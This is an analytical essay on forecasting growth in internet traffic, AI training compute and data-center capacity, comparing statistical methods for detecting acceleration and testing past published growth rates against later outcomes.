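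The shortage of new users explains only part of the slowdown. In 2022, total fixed traffic grew 10%, but ITU found that traffic per subscription grew only 3%, so subscriptions grew about 7%. Subscriptions had grown at about the same rate on average since 2019, so the slowdown of 2022 came entirely from slower growth in traffic per subscription.

Use per line depends largely on video, and people have limited time to watch it. Odlyzko calculated that an American's television viewing in 2006, at three hours a day and 1 Mbps, would amount to about 40 GB a month if it went over the internet. That was 20 times the average American's internet traffic. Moving all of it online would have multiplied traffic by 21, a one-time increase that could sustain growth of 55% a year for only seven years. Viewers moved online slowly, which Odlyzko considers one of the main reasons the growth rate fell.

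Once viewers have moved online, video traffic can grow only if they watch for longer or each hour takes more data. ITU puts the average fixed subscription in high-income countries at 505 GB a month. At 5 Mbps, a plausible rate for high-definition video, that is enough for seven and a half hours of video a day, so even a household with several viewers has limited room to watch more. Sharper pictures raise the data per hour, while better compression lowers it. If a new compression method halves the data needed for a given picture, traffic does not rise when viewers switch to a format that would otherwise need twice as much. Traffic totals combine both effects, so they don't measure how much compression has slowed growth.

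Local caches, which store copies of popular files near the people who want them, reduce traffic on long-haul links. If 10,000 households in São Paulo each stream the same 3 GB film from Miami, 30 TB crosses the sea. With a cache in São Paulo, only one 3 GB copy does. In 2012, TeleGeography named caching as a cause of slower growth in international traffic, along with slower growth in broadband subscribers in mature markets.

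Caching cannot explain why end-user traffic slowed, because a cached film watched by 10,000 subscribers still crosses 10,000 access lines. International traffic has also been growing faster than end-user traffic, at about 24% a year compared with 16–19%, when it should be growing more slowly if caching were the main cause of the slowdown.

A shortage of capacity does not explain the slowdown on fixed networks either. International internet links averaged 26% of capacity in both 2021 and 2022, and 45% at peak times. Japan was among the first countries to bring fiber to many homes, yet Odlyzko found that its traffic grew slowly and was far lower per person than in the United States. In Hong Kong, traffic growth fell from 122% in the year to February 2005 to 11% in the year to February 2008, when traffic per person was about six times the American level. Both cases are evidence against the feedback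 loop between faster connections and new uses that Coffman and Odlyzko had proposed to explain yearly doubling.

Limits on supply probably mattered more on mobile networks. US mobile data traffic more than doubled between 2012 and 2013 but grew only 26% the next year. Odlyzko thinks data caps were surely one reason. He also suggests small screens, short battery life and developers who designed apps to work with modest bandwidth.

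### Traffic that the public figures miss

Growth on the public internet can also slow because traffic moves to private networks. The blog post *How fast is Internet traffic growing?* (2008) called Odlyzko's method flawed because he looked only at public data. Odlyzko claimed that his data reflected a substantial part of the world's internet traffic, which may well have been true in 2008. The objection is stronger now because the largest companies carry so much data on their own networks.

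Mauldin reports that internet backbone providers still accounted for most international bandwidth in 2016. By 2024, content and cloud companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, accounted for almost three-quarters of it. On the routes across the Atlantic, across the Pacific and within Asia, their share was at least 80%.

TeleGeography's totals allow a rough estimate of how fast these private networks have grown. Used international bandwidth rose from about 2,100 Tbps in 2020 to 6,400 Tbps in 2024, while the public internet's part rose from about 600 to about 1,500 Tbps. The rest rose from 1,500 to 4,900 Tbps, or about 34% a year, compared with 25% for the public internet. A forecaster who looked only at public internet figures would therefore have underestimated growth in demand for international cables.

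Still, growth has slowed. Growth in used bandwidth, including private networks, fell from 45% in 2020 to 29% in 2024, and was below 30% again in 2025, according to LACNIC's post. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the fall because 2020 was the pandemic year. But even at the private networks' 34% growth rate, bandwidth doubles about every 28 months, far slower than doubling every year.

The larger gap in the record is domestic traffic that doesn't reach end users. Used international bandwidth covers only links that cross a border, and ITU counts only traffic that reaches end users. If a cloud company doubled the traffic between its data centers in Ohio and Virginia, none of the international or end-user series in the table would change.

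### A small upturn in mobile traffic

The growth rate of mobile traffic has recently risen a little. A chart from the Swiss regulator in ComCom's *Mobile data traffic* (2025) shows the global rate falling from nearly 100% in 2018 to about 20–25% in 2024. Ericsson (2025), the network equipment maker, reported growth of 20% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, slightly more than it had expected. It reported 22% for the year to the first quarter of 2026, which IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson's June 2026 Mobility Report Highlights + AI impact on network traffic* (2026) also describes as above expectations. The rate was 23% in the second quarter, according to Ericsson's *Continued strong growth of mobile network data traffic in Q2 2026* (2026), and 22% in the third.

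Ericsson attributes the 2026 growth mainly to India and North America, and to people watching more video. In *The growth rate in mobile traffic has picked up*, an article for the consultancy Analysys Mason, Wood calls the upturn surprising and says that AI is not driving it. Brodsky interviewed many operators of the public internet's backbone, who told him that AI had not yet produced a massive surge in traffic.

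IEEE ComSoc comes closest to crediting AI, in an article that attributes much of the imbalance between uploads and downloads to AI agents and user-generated content. Uploads grew faster than downloads at 43 of the 55 operators that Ericsson analyzed. However, Ericsson (2026) found that generative AI traffic at one operator rose from 0.06% to 0.31% of mobile data over 18 months. If that operator's total traffic grew 22% a year, AI accounted for about 1% of the increase in traffic. About 30% of the AI traffic was uploads, so if uploads made up a typical 10% of total traffic, AI accounted for just under 1% of uploads. Ericsson warns against assuming that other operators have seen the same growth in AI's share.

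Neither fixed traffic nor international bandwidth has had a similar upturn. Mobile networks carry about a sixth of end-user traffic by ITU's figures, and perhaps a quarter by Ericsson's higher estimate of mobile data. A rise of three percentage points in mobile growth therefore adds less than one point to total traffic growth.

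## Telling steady growth from accelerating growth

The recent upturn in mobile traffic growth may be noise, the start of a burst or the start of accelerating growth, and a few quarters of data are not enough to tell which. The three lead to very different forecasts. In an example below, growth that accelerates strongly from the first day takes nearly four years to distinguish from noise, and by then a forecast of steady growth is too low by a factor of about four.

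### Equations for five kinds of growth

In these equations, *x* is a quantity divided by its starting value and *t* is time in years. The rate *r* is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor, so growth of 2.5× a year means *r* = 0.916.

Steady growth needs only one rate:

x = e^(rt)

Forecasting steady growth means assuming that whatever drives the growth increases in proportion to the quantity itself. To keep growing at the same rate, an industry that has become ten times larger must add ten times as much in a year as it did before.

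A burst that ends at a breakpoint *s* has two rates, the second lower than the first:

x = e^(r₁t) up to time s, then x = e^(r₁s + r₂(t − s))

Data from before the breakpoint contain no information about when it will come or how low the growth rate will be afterward. A forecaster has to infer both from knowledge of the causes.

If the rate instead rises by a fixed amount *a* each year, it equals r + at at time t, and the quantity follows

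x = e^(rt + at²/2)

This is the simplest kind of accelerating growth. The quantity soon becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of feedback loops in AI research, treats growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity as important and neglected.

Hyperbolic growth makes the rate depend on the quantity's own size:

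dx/dt = r·x^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of r·x^b, which rises as x grows. The solution is x = (1 − brt)^(−1/b), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(br), when the bracket reaches zero. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. No real quantity can become infinite, so hyperbolic growth must fail before that date, though it may describe the years leading up to it.

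Logistic growth slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling *K*:

x = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

In logistic growth, the growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where x is the current level, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when x is far below K. The rate is 99% of r when x is at 1% of the ceiling and 90% of r when x is at 10%, so early data look like steady growth.

The table gives an example of each curve. The burst series grows 2.5× a year for two years, then 1.5× a year. In the rising-rate series, the logarithmic growth rate increases each year by a fifth of its initial value. The hyperbolic series has b = 0.22, which makes its rate rise equally fast at the start. The logistic series has a ceiling of 100.

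| Year | Steady | Burst | Rising rate | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 16 | 9.4 | 36 | 67 | 14 |
| 4 | 39 | 14 | 169 | 1,590 | 28 |
| 5 | 98 | 21 | 965 | infinite | 50 |

These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast. After t years, the rising-rate path divided by the steady path is e^(at²/2), with a = 0.183. The ratio reaches 2 after about 2.75 years and 10 after about 5 years, when the hyperbolic series also becomes infinite.

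Over the first four years, uncertainty about the steady growth rate can matter as much as whether growth accelerates. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's January 2026 interval for growth in chip sales give four-year forecasts that differ by a factor of 5.3. The table's steady and accelerating forecasts for year 4 differ by a factor of 4.3.

### Fitting a line to past data

The standard way to estimate a growth rate is to take the logarithm of each observation and fit a straight line by least squares:

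ln x = α + βt + ε

The growth factor is e^β, and ε is the error in each observation. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) lists the method's assumptions as a straight trend on a logarithmic scale and errors that are independent, equally variable throughout and normally distributed. In the paper's data on storage, communication and computing, the trends were not straight on that scale and the errors were not independent.

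Fitting a curve to the logarithms of the data gives a 20% error the same weight whether the quantity is 100 or 100,000. Without logarithms, the largest values dominate the fit. The research group METR estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of these lengths. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted a logistic curve to the lengths themselves for 15 leading models and found that growth had passed its midpoint in June 2025. Because this fit minimized squared errors in hours and minutes, the few most recent models largely determined where the curve bent.

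Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model released did not follow the predicted path, and argues that growth need not level off just when somebody fits an S-curve to it. Ge and colleagues had claimed only that the data could not rule out a plateau. They also prove that the product of several S-curves with staggered midpoints keeps growing until the last one levels off, though its growth rate falls as each of the others does. Past growth may therefore have depended on a series of breakthroughs, and the growth record does not show whether another is coming.

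The slope also depends on the window. A long window gives a more precise estimate if the growth rate was constant, but an outdated one if the rate changed, as with the internet host counts up to 1992.

An unusually low first value makes the estimated growth rate too high. Suppose that five yearly values grow 2.5× a year, except that the first is half what the trend implies. Least squares then gives a growth factor of 2.87×, and the CAGR gives 2.97×. With ten yearly values, least squares gives 2.6×. A fit can also overstate later growth if it includes years when a small field was catching up with a larger one. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5× a year between 2017 and May 2024, but that of the largest ones grew only about 5× a year after they caught up with the rest of AI around 2020.

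Fitting only record-setting points can also distort the result, because it leaves out any stall. If a quantity's yearly values are 100, 200, 400, 390, 380 and 395, the records are 100, 200 and 400, and a trend fitted to them shows yearly doubling even though growth has stopped.

Records also overstate growth when the number of observations rises and each contains errors. The highest of 20 estimates is more likely to be a large overestimate than the higher of two. Suppose that the true size of the largest AI systems doubles every year and that a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of two. If analysts publish two estimates in the first year and 20 in the sixth, the highest estimate of each year grows about 2.4× a year on average.

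Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with these problems by preparing each data set in four ways. One version carries the best result forward each day, so a stall appears as a flat stretch. Another draws a line between successive records, so more frequent releases do not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

### Testing for a change in the rate

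The Chow test checks for a breakpoint at a known date. An analyst fits one line to the whole series, then a separate line to the data on each side of the date. If the two lines reduce the squared errors by more than chance would, the rate probably changed.

The date of a possible breakpoint is usually unknown, so the analyst tries many dates and keeps the best. With enough tries, some date will look like a breakpoint by luck, so the test needs a stricter threshold. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare make this point and add that the test needs a further correction when errors in neighboring periods are correlated. An analyst who picks the date where the line on a chart seems to bend, then tests it as if it were known in advance, will find too many breakpoints.

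*A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting* (Boot and Pick, 2017) shows that ignoring a small breakpoint, even a real one, makes forecasts more accurate. Suppose that growth jumps from 2.5× to 3× a year and that quarterly data have independent errors of 20%. After a year, a line fitted to the four new points has a standard error of about a factor of 1.4, so the estimate could easily be 2.1× or 4.3×, while the old rate is wrong by a factor of only 1.2. After two years, the standard error falls to a factor of about 1.13, and the new data give the better estimate.

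A curve with extra parameters always fits the past at least as well as the simpler curve it extends. Analysts therefore use scores that penalize each parameter. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of observations, and *L* is the likelihood, or how probable the observations are if the fitted curve is right. Lower scores are better. With 40 observations, the BIC adds 3.7 for each parameter and the AIC adds 2. A breakpoint adds two parameters, a date and a second slope, so it has to raise ln L by at least 3.7 to improve the BIC.

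Both scores evaluate a curve on the data the analyst used to fit it. Cross-validation is a harder test, because the analyst hides some of the data, fits the curve to the rest and checks how well it predicts the hidden part. The two methods can favor different curves. For the training compute of Google DeepMind's largest models, the BIC strongly favored a breakpoint, but the simple trend predicted the hidden models slightly better, and Epoch AI kept the simple trend.

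When testing a forecasting method, the hidden data should be later than the data used to fit the curves. In its study of AI capabilities, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and measured how well they predicted the next six months. It then added one observation and repeated the test. On three of four measures of capability, progress had sped up relative to a single straight line starting in 2023. Two straight lines described the data best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

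A single step up in the growth rate, continuous acceleration and a temporary burst that has not yet ended can all fit the same years of data about equally well. *What Next?*, a late-1990s paper on research goals in computing, notes that deployed bandwidth seemed to be more than tripling every year and that progress in information technology seemed to be accelerating. By then, growth in Internet traffic had already slowed from the burst of 1995–96 to a doubling about once a year.

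Searches for breakpoints also raise many false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests one such search on simulated scores of AI models. When progress suddenly became twice as fast, the search found the change within two or three months under moderate noise. But when nothing changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average and 54% in the worst case. An acceleration found this way is a good reason to look for other evidence, such as a surge in chip orders, but isn't enough on its own to justify doubling a building program.

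### Treating a trend as a random walk

Fitting a line assumes that errors are temporary. If sales are 20% above the line this year, that has no effect on where they will be next year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue that a random walk with drift describes technology better:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, the drift *μ* is the average yearly change in *y*, and *n* is a random shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a lucky year leaves the cost permanently lower than it would have been.

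When shocks are independent and permanent, a forecast should start from the latest value, even if that value lies far from the fitted line. The best estimate of the drift is then the total change divided by the number of years, which is the same calculation as the CAGR. Ignoring the years in the middle would be a weakness if errors were temporary, but here it loses nothing because the final value already includes every shock.

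Forecast errors also grow faster with the horizon. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* past yearly changes, the expected squared error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from new shocks that add up over the forecast period. The second comes from estimating the drift with limited data, and it eventually dominates. When the forecaster must also estimate K from a short series, the error is larger still.

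The table applies the formula to four years of past data with K = 0.3, so a typical shock moves the quantity by about 35%. Each entry is one standard deviation, so a factor of 2.3 means the result could easily be 2.3 times the forecast or the forecast divided by 2.3. The last column allows for correlation between successive shocks, at the strength Farmer and Lafond found necessary.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks | Correlated shocks |
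|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 1.7× | 1.8× |
| 4 | 2.3× | 2.9× |
| 8 | 4.3× | 6.6× |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each past year, they estimated the drift using only the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

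The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. A model in which a good year tends to follow a good year, with a single value for the strength of that correlation, matched the errors well at nearly all 20 horizons. The value is uncertain because Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the forecast errors, and estimates taken directly from the individual series were much lower.

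Two of their results favor steady growth as a default. Forecasts improved with more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the practical limit for most of the series. This would be unlikely if rates of improvement often changed permanently. Actual progress at the longest horizons was also, if anything, slightly slower than forecast. However, they kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record, which may have excluded some where progress stopped. Most of the data are also unit costs, while the amount of computing power sold also depends on how much buyers spend, which can change faster.

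*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applied the same kind of test to curves that predict cost from cumulative production, but it took future production as known. Someone forecasting AI compute cannot do that, because future production is what they are trying to forecast.

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the typical yearly shock, K, was on average about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For something that grows 2.5× a year, this would imply a typical yearly shock of about a factor of two. The relation is based on cost data and may not apply to chip sales, but it is a reason not to assume that fast growth will be smooth.

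A sensible forecast can be wide even with a long record. The price of solar modules had fallen about 10% a year since 1980, but Farmer and Lafond, using 33 years of data, still gave a probability of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also warn that single-number forecasts can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large.

### Faster-than-exponential growth over a century

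The best evidence for long-run acceleration in information technology comes from Nagy and colleagues. They studied six series covering storage density, cable bandwidth, calculation speed and the cost of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century and span several generations of technology. The storage data, for instance, run from punched cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks.

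They fitted a curve in which one parameter determines whether growth is slower than exponential, exponential or faster. They also allowed errors close together in time to be correlated, which makes the test more demanding. In all six series, the parameter implied faster-than-exponential growth, and the difference from steady growth was statistically significant.

The fitted curves are hyperbolic, so their doubling times fall by a constant amount each year and eventually reach zero. Nagy and colleagues calculated when this would happen for each series but found the dates far too uncertain to be meaningful. They add that growth would have to change before then anyway.

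They could not establish that growth was hyperbolic. A curve made of two exponentials joined at a breakpoint had a better BIC score than the hyperbola in five of the six series. A double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, did worse than the hyperbola in four. All these differences were too small to show which curve was right, even though the curves give very different forecasts a few decades ahead. The evidence against one constant growth rate for the whole period is strong, but it is consistent with a single increase long ago and steady growth since.

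Nagy and colleagues used only record-setting points, which could exaggerate the acceleration if later decades have more observations. This effect is probably too small to explain their result, because a fivefold overstatement built up over a century would add less than 2% a year to growth. A bigger limitation is that they fitted all the curves to past data without testing any forecasts, and they acknowledge that such fits are unreliable.

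Their finding does not conflict with the results for the 53 technologies. Farmer worked on both studies, and he and Lafond suggest that exponential improvement may be a reasonable approximation for spans of up to about 50 years. An acceleration spread over a century can make little difference to a five-year forecast. The bandwidth series records only what the best cables could carry. Faster cables do not imply faster growth in traffic, because the amount people send depends on what they use the network for.

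### How long acceleration takes to detect

To look for acceleration, an analyst can add a squared term to the fitted line:

ln x = α + βt + ct² + ε

The coefficient *c* measures the bend. In the rising-rate example it is half of a, or about 0.092. If the data contain *n* evenly spaced observations over *T* years, with independent errors of size σ, the standard error of the bend is about

σ√(180/(nT⁴))

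The number 180 reflects how much of the squared term a straight line can fit. Over a short period, a line can fit nearly all of it, so the length of the record matters much more than the number of observations. Doubling the length with the same number of observations cuts the standard error by three quarters, while doubling the number of observations within the same period cuts it by less than a third.

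With quarterly data and 20% errors, the standard error of the estimated bend is about 0.24 after two years, more than twice the bend. After three years it is 0.086, about equal to the bend. The bend reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, only after about 3.9 years. By then the quantity is about 3.9 times the first forecast.

Even 3.9 years is optimistic, because the estimated bend then has only about a 50% chance of passing the threshold. Random errors are as likely to reduce the estimate as to increase it. For an 80% chance, the analyst has to wait about 4.4 years, when the gap is sixfold.

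| Data | Years until the bend reaches two standard errors | Accelerating path ÷ steady path |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 10% independent noise | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Monthly, 20% independent noise | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Quarterly, 20% independent noise | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Quarterly, 20% noise, correlation of 0.5 between quarters | 4.8 | 8 |
| Random walk, typical yearly shock of 30% | 5.0 | 10 |
| Quarterly, 40% independent noise | 5.1 | 11 |

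Correlated noise makes acceleration take longer to detect because each new observation partly repeats the last one. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring quarters, three observations carry about as much information as one independent observation. If the series is a random walk, measuring it more often does not help, so monthly sales figures would reveal acceleration no sooner than yearly ones. The uncertainty in that case comes from the shocks to the series, not from the measurements.

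These waits are far longer than the two or three months in the simulations of AI benchmark scores. Those simulations tested how soon a sudden doubling of the rate could be detected, using a method that allowed a high risk of false alarms. In the rising-rate example, the logarithmic rate takes five years to double.

A forecaster would notice much sooner that the original forecast was too low. After about two years, the quantity is roughly 50% above it, which is twice the typical error. But a higher steady rate would explain that gap just as well. Fitting a new straight line to all the data at 3.9 years would give estimated growth of about 3.6× a year, when the true rate had reached about 5.1×. Regular updating therefore reduces the error, but straight-line forecasts remain too low for as long as the acceleration continues.

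### The costs of building too much and too little

Because planners have to order capacity before the data can settle the question, the best plan depends on the cost of each kind of mistake as well as on the forecast. Suppose that each unit of unused capacity costs *u* and each unit of missing capacity costs *v*. The expected cost is lowest if the chance of having enough capacity is

v / (u + v)

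Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule, after a seller who must decide in the morning how many papers to stock.

The same demand forecast can justify capacity plans that differ by more than a factor of three, depending on the relative costs of shortage and surplus. Suppose a planner expects demand to multiply by 39 over four years, with an uncertainty of a factor of 2.3 either way, as in the independent-shock table above. If a missing unit and an unused unit cost the same, the planner should build 39 times today's capacity. If a missing unit costs three times as much as an unused one, the planner should build about 69 times today's capacity. If an unused unit costs three times as much as a missing one, the planner should build about 22 times today's capacity.

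The cost of a surplus depends on how quickly growth fills it. A planner who builds for accelerating growth when growth is actually steady has 4.3 times too much capacity in year 4. If demand keeps growing 2.5× a year, it catches up in about 1.6 years. For international bandwidth, which grows about 23% a year, catching up would take seven years. The owner pays for the unused capacity until demand catches up, and if the surplus consists of chips, they lose value as newer models come out. Network companies made the mistake of building for faster growth than they got around 2000.

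A capacity shortage lasts at least as long as it takes to build more, which is about two years for a gigawatt-scale data center. If a company waited until the acceleration was statistically significant before ordering enough capacity for it, the new capacity would arrive after about 5.9 years, when demand was 23 times the original steady forecast. By then, its customers would probably have gone to a competitor or found a way to use less.

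Building too little is also easier to correct than building too much, because a company can usually add more later but cannot get most of its money back if it overbuilds. This favors building in stages. A planner can secure the parts with the longest lead times early, such as land and a power connection, and wait to order chips until closer to when they are needed. The early commitment costs relatively little if growth turns out to be a burst, and it shortens the shortage if growth accelerates.

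## AI compute: how fast it has grown and how the fits changed

Published growth rates for AI training compute range from less than 1.5× a year to more than 11×. Most of the disagreement comes from which systems and years each analyst included. Growth rates for AI hardware are closer together, at about 2.5× to 3.3× a year, but the estimated rate for chip sales fell when Epoch AI refitted it in October 2026.

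### Fits to training compute

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. In 2019, Girish Sastry and others added ten papers from before 2012, a period when training compute doubled only about every two years.

Two years later, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled after *AI and Compute* appeared. The largest training run of 2020, which produced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest run of 2017, which produced the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that the doubling time between 2018 and 2020 was more than two years.

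In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues tried to explain these conflicting results with a data set three times as large as any before it. They collected data on 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and fitted three separate lines. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months. Then deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, became popular, and the doubling time for most systems fell to 5.7 months. In late 2015 a few companies began to train much larger models, starting with AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. These models used about 100 or more times as much compute as other systems of their time, and their compute doubled every 9.9 months.

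The line for large-scale models is the least certain of the three. Sevilla and colleagues chose by intuition which systems belonged to it, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold. They say they are not confident in the distinction. The line is based on only 16 systems, so the slower growth may be noise. When they counted only record-setting models, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015.

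Epoch AI's current estimate covers only frontier language models, meaning those among the five largest. It puts growth in their training compute at 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The 90% confidence interval is 4× to 6× a year. Over four years, training compute would grow 256-fold at the lower rate and 1,296-fold at the higher one.

| Fit | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
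|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov | The same 15 plus 7 newer ones | 2018–2020 | Over 2 years | Under 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, before deep learning | 19 | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale | 72 | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale | 16 | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
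| Epoch AI, frontier language models | Five largest at any time | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

### Why the estimates differ

According to Sevilla and colleagues, the earlier analysts studied too few systems and assumed a single trend, so they could not see that a separate group of much larger models had appeared.

To see how large this effect could be, suppose that an analyst's data start with ordinary-sized systems in 2012 and end with large-scale ones six years later. Ordinary systems grew 4.3× a year. A one-time 100-fold jump, spread over six years, multiplies that rate by about 2.15, so growth appears to be 9.3× a year. A 300-fold jump raises it to 11×, close to what Amodei and Hernandez found. Their 3.4-month doubling time may therefore reflect a change in who paid for the largest training runs, plus a much slower underlying trend.

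Lyzhov's comparison has the opposite problem, because it starts just after the jump and from an unusually large system. The paper that introduced GPT-3 gave its training compute as about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so by Lyzhov's comparison AlphaGo Zero must have used about 2.1 × 10²³. When AlphaGo Zero appeared, the large-scale line of Sevilla and colleagues was at about 2.3 × 10²², a ninth of that. By the time GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the line had risen to about 2 × 10²³. Most of the stall came from AlphaGo Zero being so far above the line.

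The estimates agree better when they use more systems or a longer window. Sevilla and colleagues get a doubling time of 5.6 months when they fit one line to all 98 of their systems from 2010 to 2022, and starting in 2012 barely changes the result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites growth of 4.1× a year for notable models since 2010. Epoch AI's estimate of 5× a year is a little higher, but it covers a different period and only the largest language models.

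None of these fits measures all the compute a developer uses. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, according to the media reports behind Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A developer can make its largest run grow faster than its total compute by shifting compute from experiments to that run.

### Testing two old baselines

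In mid-2026, the largest training run with a public estimate was still that of Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. We can therefore test the older growth rates against almost eight years of later progress, from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to Grok 4.

| Doubling time assumed from October 2017 | Growth by July 2025 | Forecast (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
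|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 170 million× | 3.6 × 10³¹ | 70,000 times too high |
| 5.7 months | 82,000× | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 34 times too high |
| 9.9 months | 670× | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 times too low |
| 2 years | 15× | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 160 times too low |
| Estimated outcome: 8.3 months | 2,400× | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

A forecast based on the 3.4-month doubling time in *AI and Compute* would have been too high by almost five orders of magnitude, and one based on Lyzhov's two-year doubling time would have been too low by more than two. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero is rough because it depends on a ratio between two other estimates. Even if it were wrong by a factor of three, the 3.4-month forecast would still be at least 20,000 times too high and the two-year forecast at least 50 times too low.

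The test is less helpful for choosing between the two moderate rates. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, a doubling time of 9.9 months gives the best forecast. But AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend, and a forecaster could reasonably have started from the large-scale line instead. In that case 5.7 months does better, at about 4 times too high, while 9.9 months is about 30 times too low. So the choice of starting point can matter as much as the choice of rate. (The 3.4-month forecast is still about 8,000 times too high.)

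Growth was also far from steady. The record rose 17% a year between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, then grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. From mid-2020 to July 2025 it rose about 1,600-fold, whereas at the earlier rate it would have little more than doubled.

Nobody outside the companies can check whether training compute is still growing 5× a year, because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published their figures and no public estimates for those models have appeared. If growth had continued at 5×, the largest training run in July 2026 would have needed about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By November 2026 the largest known data center could have completed such a run in about seven weeks at 40% of peak speed, a typical assumption for large runs. It had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second.

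That shows only that the trend could have continued. Estimates of the companies' total compute are too wide to show whether it did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. How much of that went into any single model is unknown.

### Supercomputers and data centers

The largest AI supercomputers have grown more slowly than the largest training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems rose 2.5× a year between January 2019 and March 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4× to 2.7×. The fit uses 57 systems that were each among the world's ten most powerful when they began operating. More chips and better chips each contributed about half of the growth, or 1.6× a year.

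If training compute grows 5× a year and the machines' computing power only 2.5×, the remaining factor of 2 must come mainly from longer training runs and more efficient use of the chips. Part of the gap also comes from counting government systems among the top ten machines, since public-sector systems grew 1.9× a year, compared with 2.7× for company-owned ones.

The estimate is less certain than its narrow confidence interval implies. The data set covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. The fit excludes several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, because the data from those years are too limited. The estimate also depends on using the top ten systems rather than only the largest. In March 2025 the leading system, xAI's Colossus, was more than 50 times as powerful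 as Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019. That is growth of only about 1.9× a year, so a forecaster who tracked only the record-holder would have estimated much slower growth.

Since then, the record has grown faster. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3× a year.

| Date | Largest AI data center | H100-equivalents |
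|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3,700,000 |

This fit covers less than two years and includes only record-holders, so it uses far less data than the supercomputer trend. Starting it at a notable event, the opening of Colossus 1, could also distort the rate.

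Still, the slower trend has been too low so far. Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, all H100s or closely related H200s. With growth of 2.5× a year from there, the largest site would have had about 920,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, but Colossus 2 had 1.5 million. Extending the seven-month doubling from its fitted starting point gives 1.3 million.

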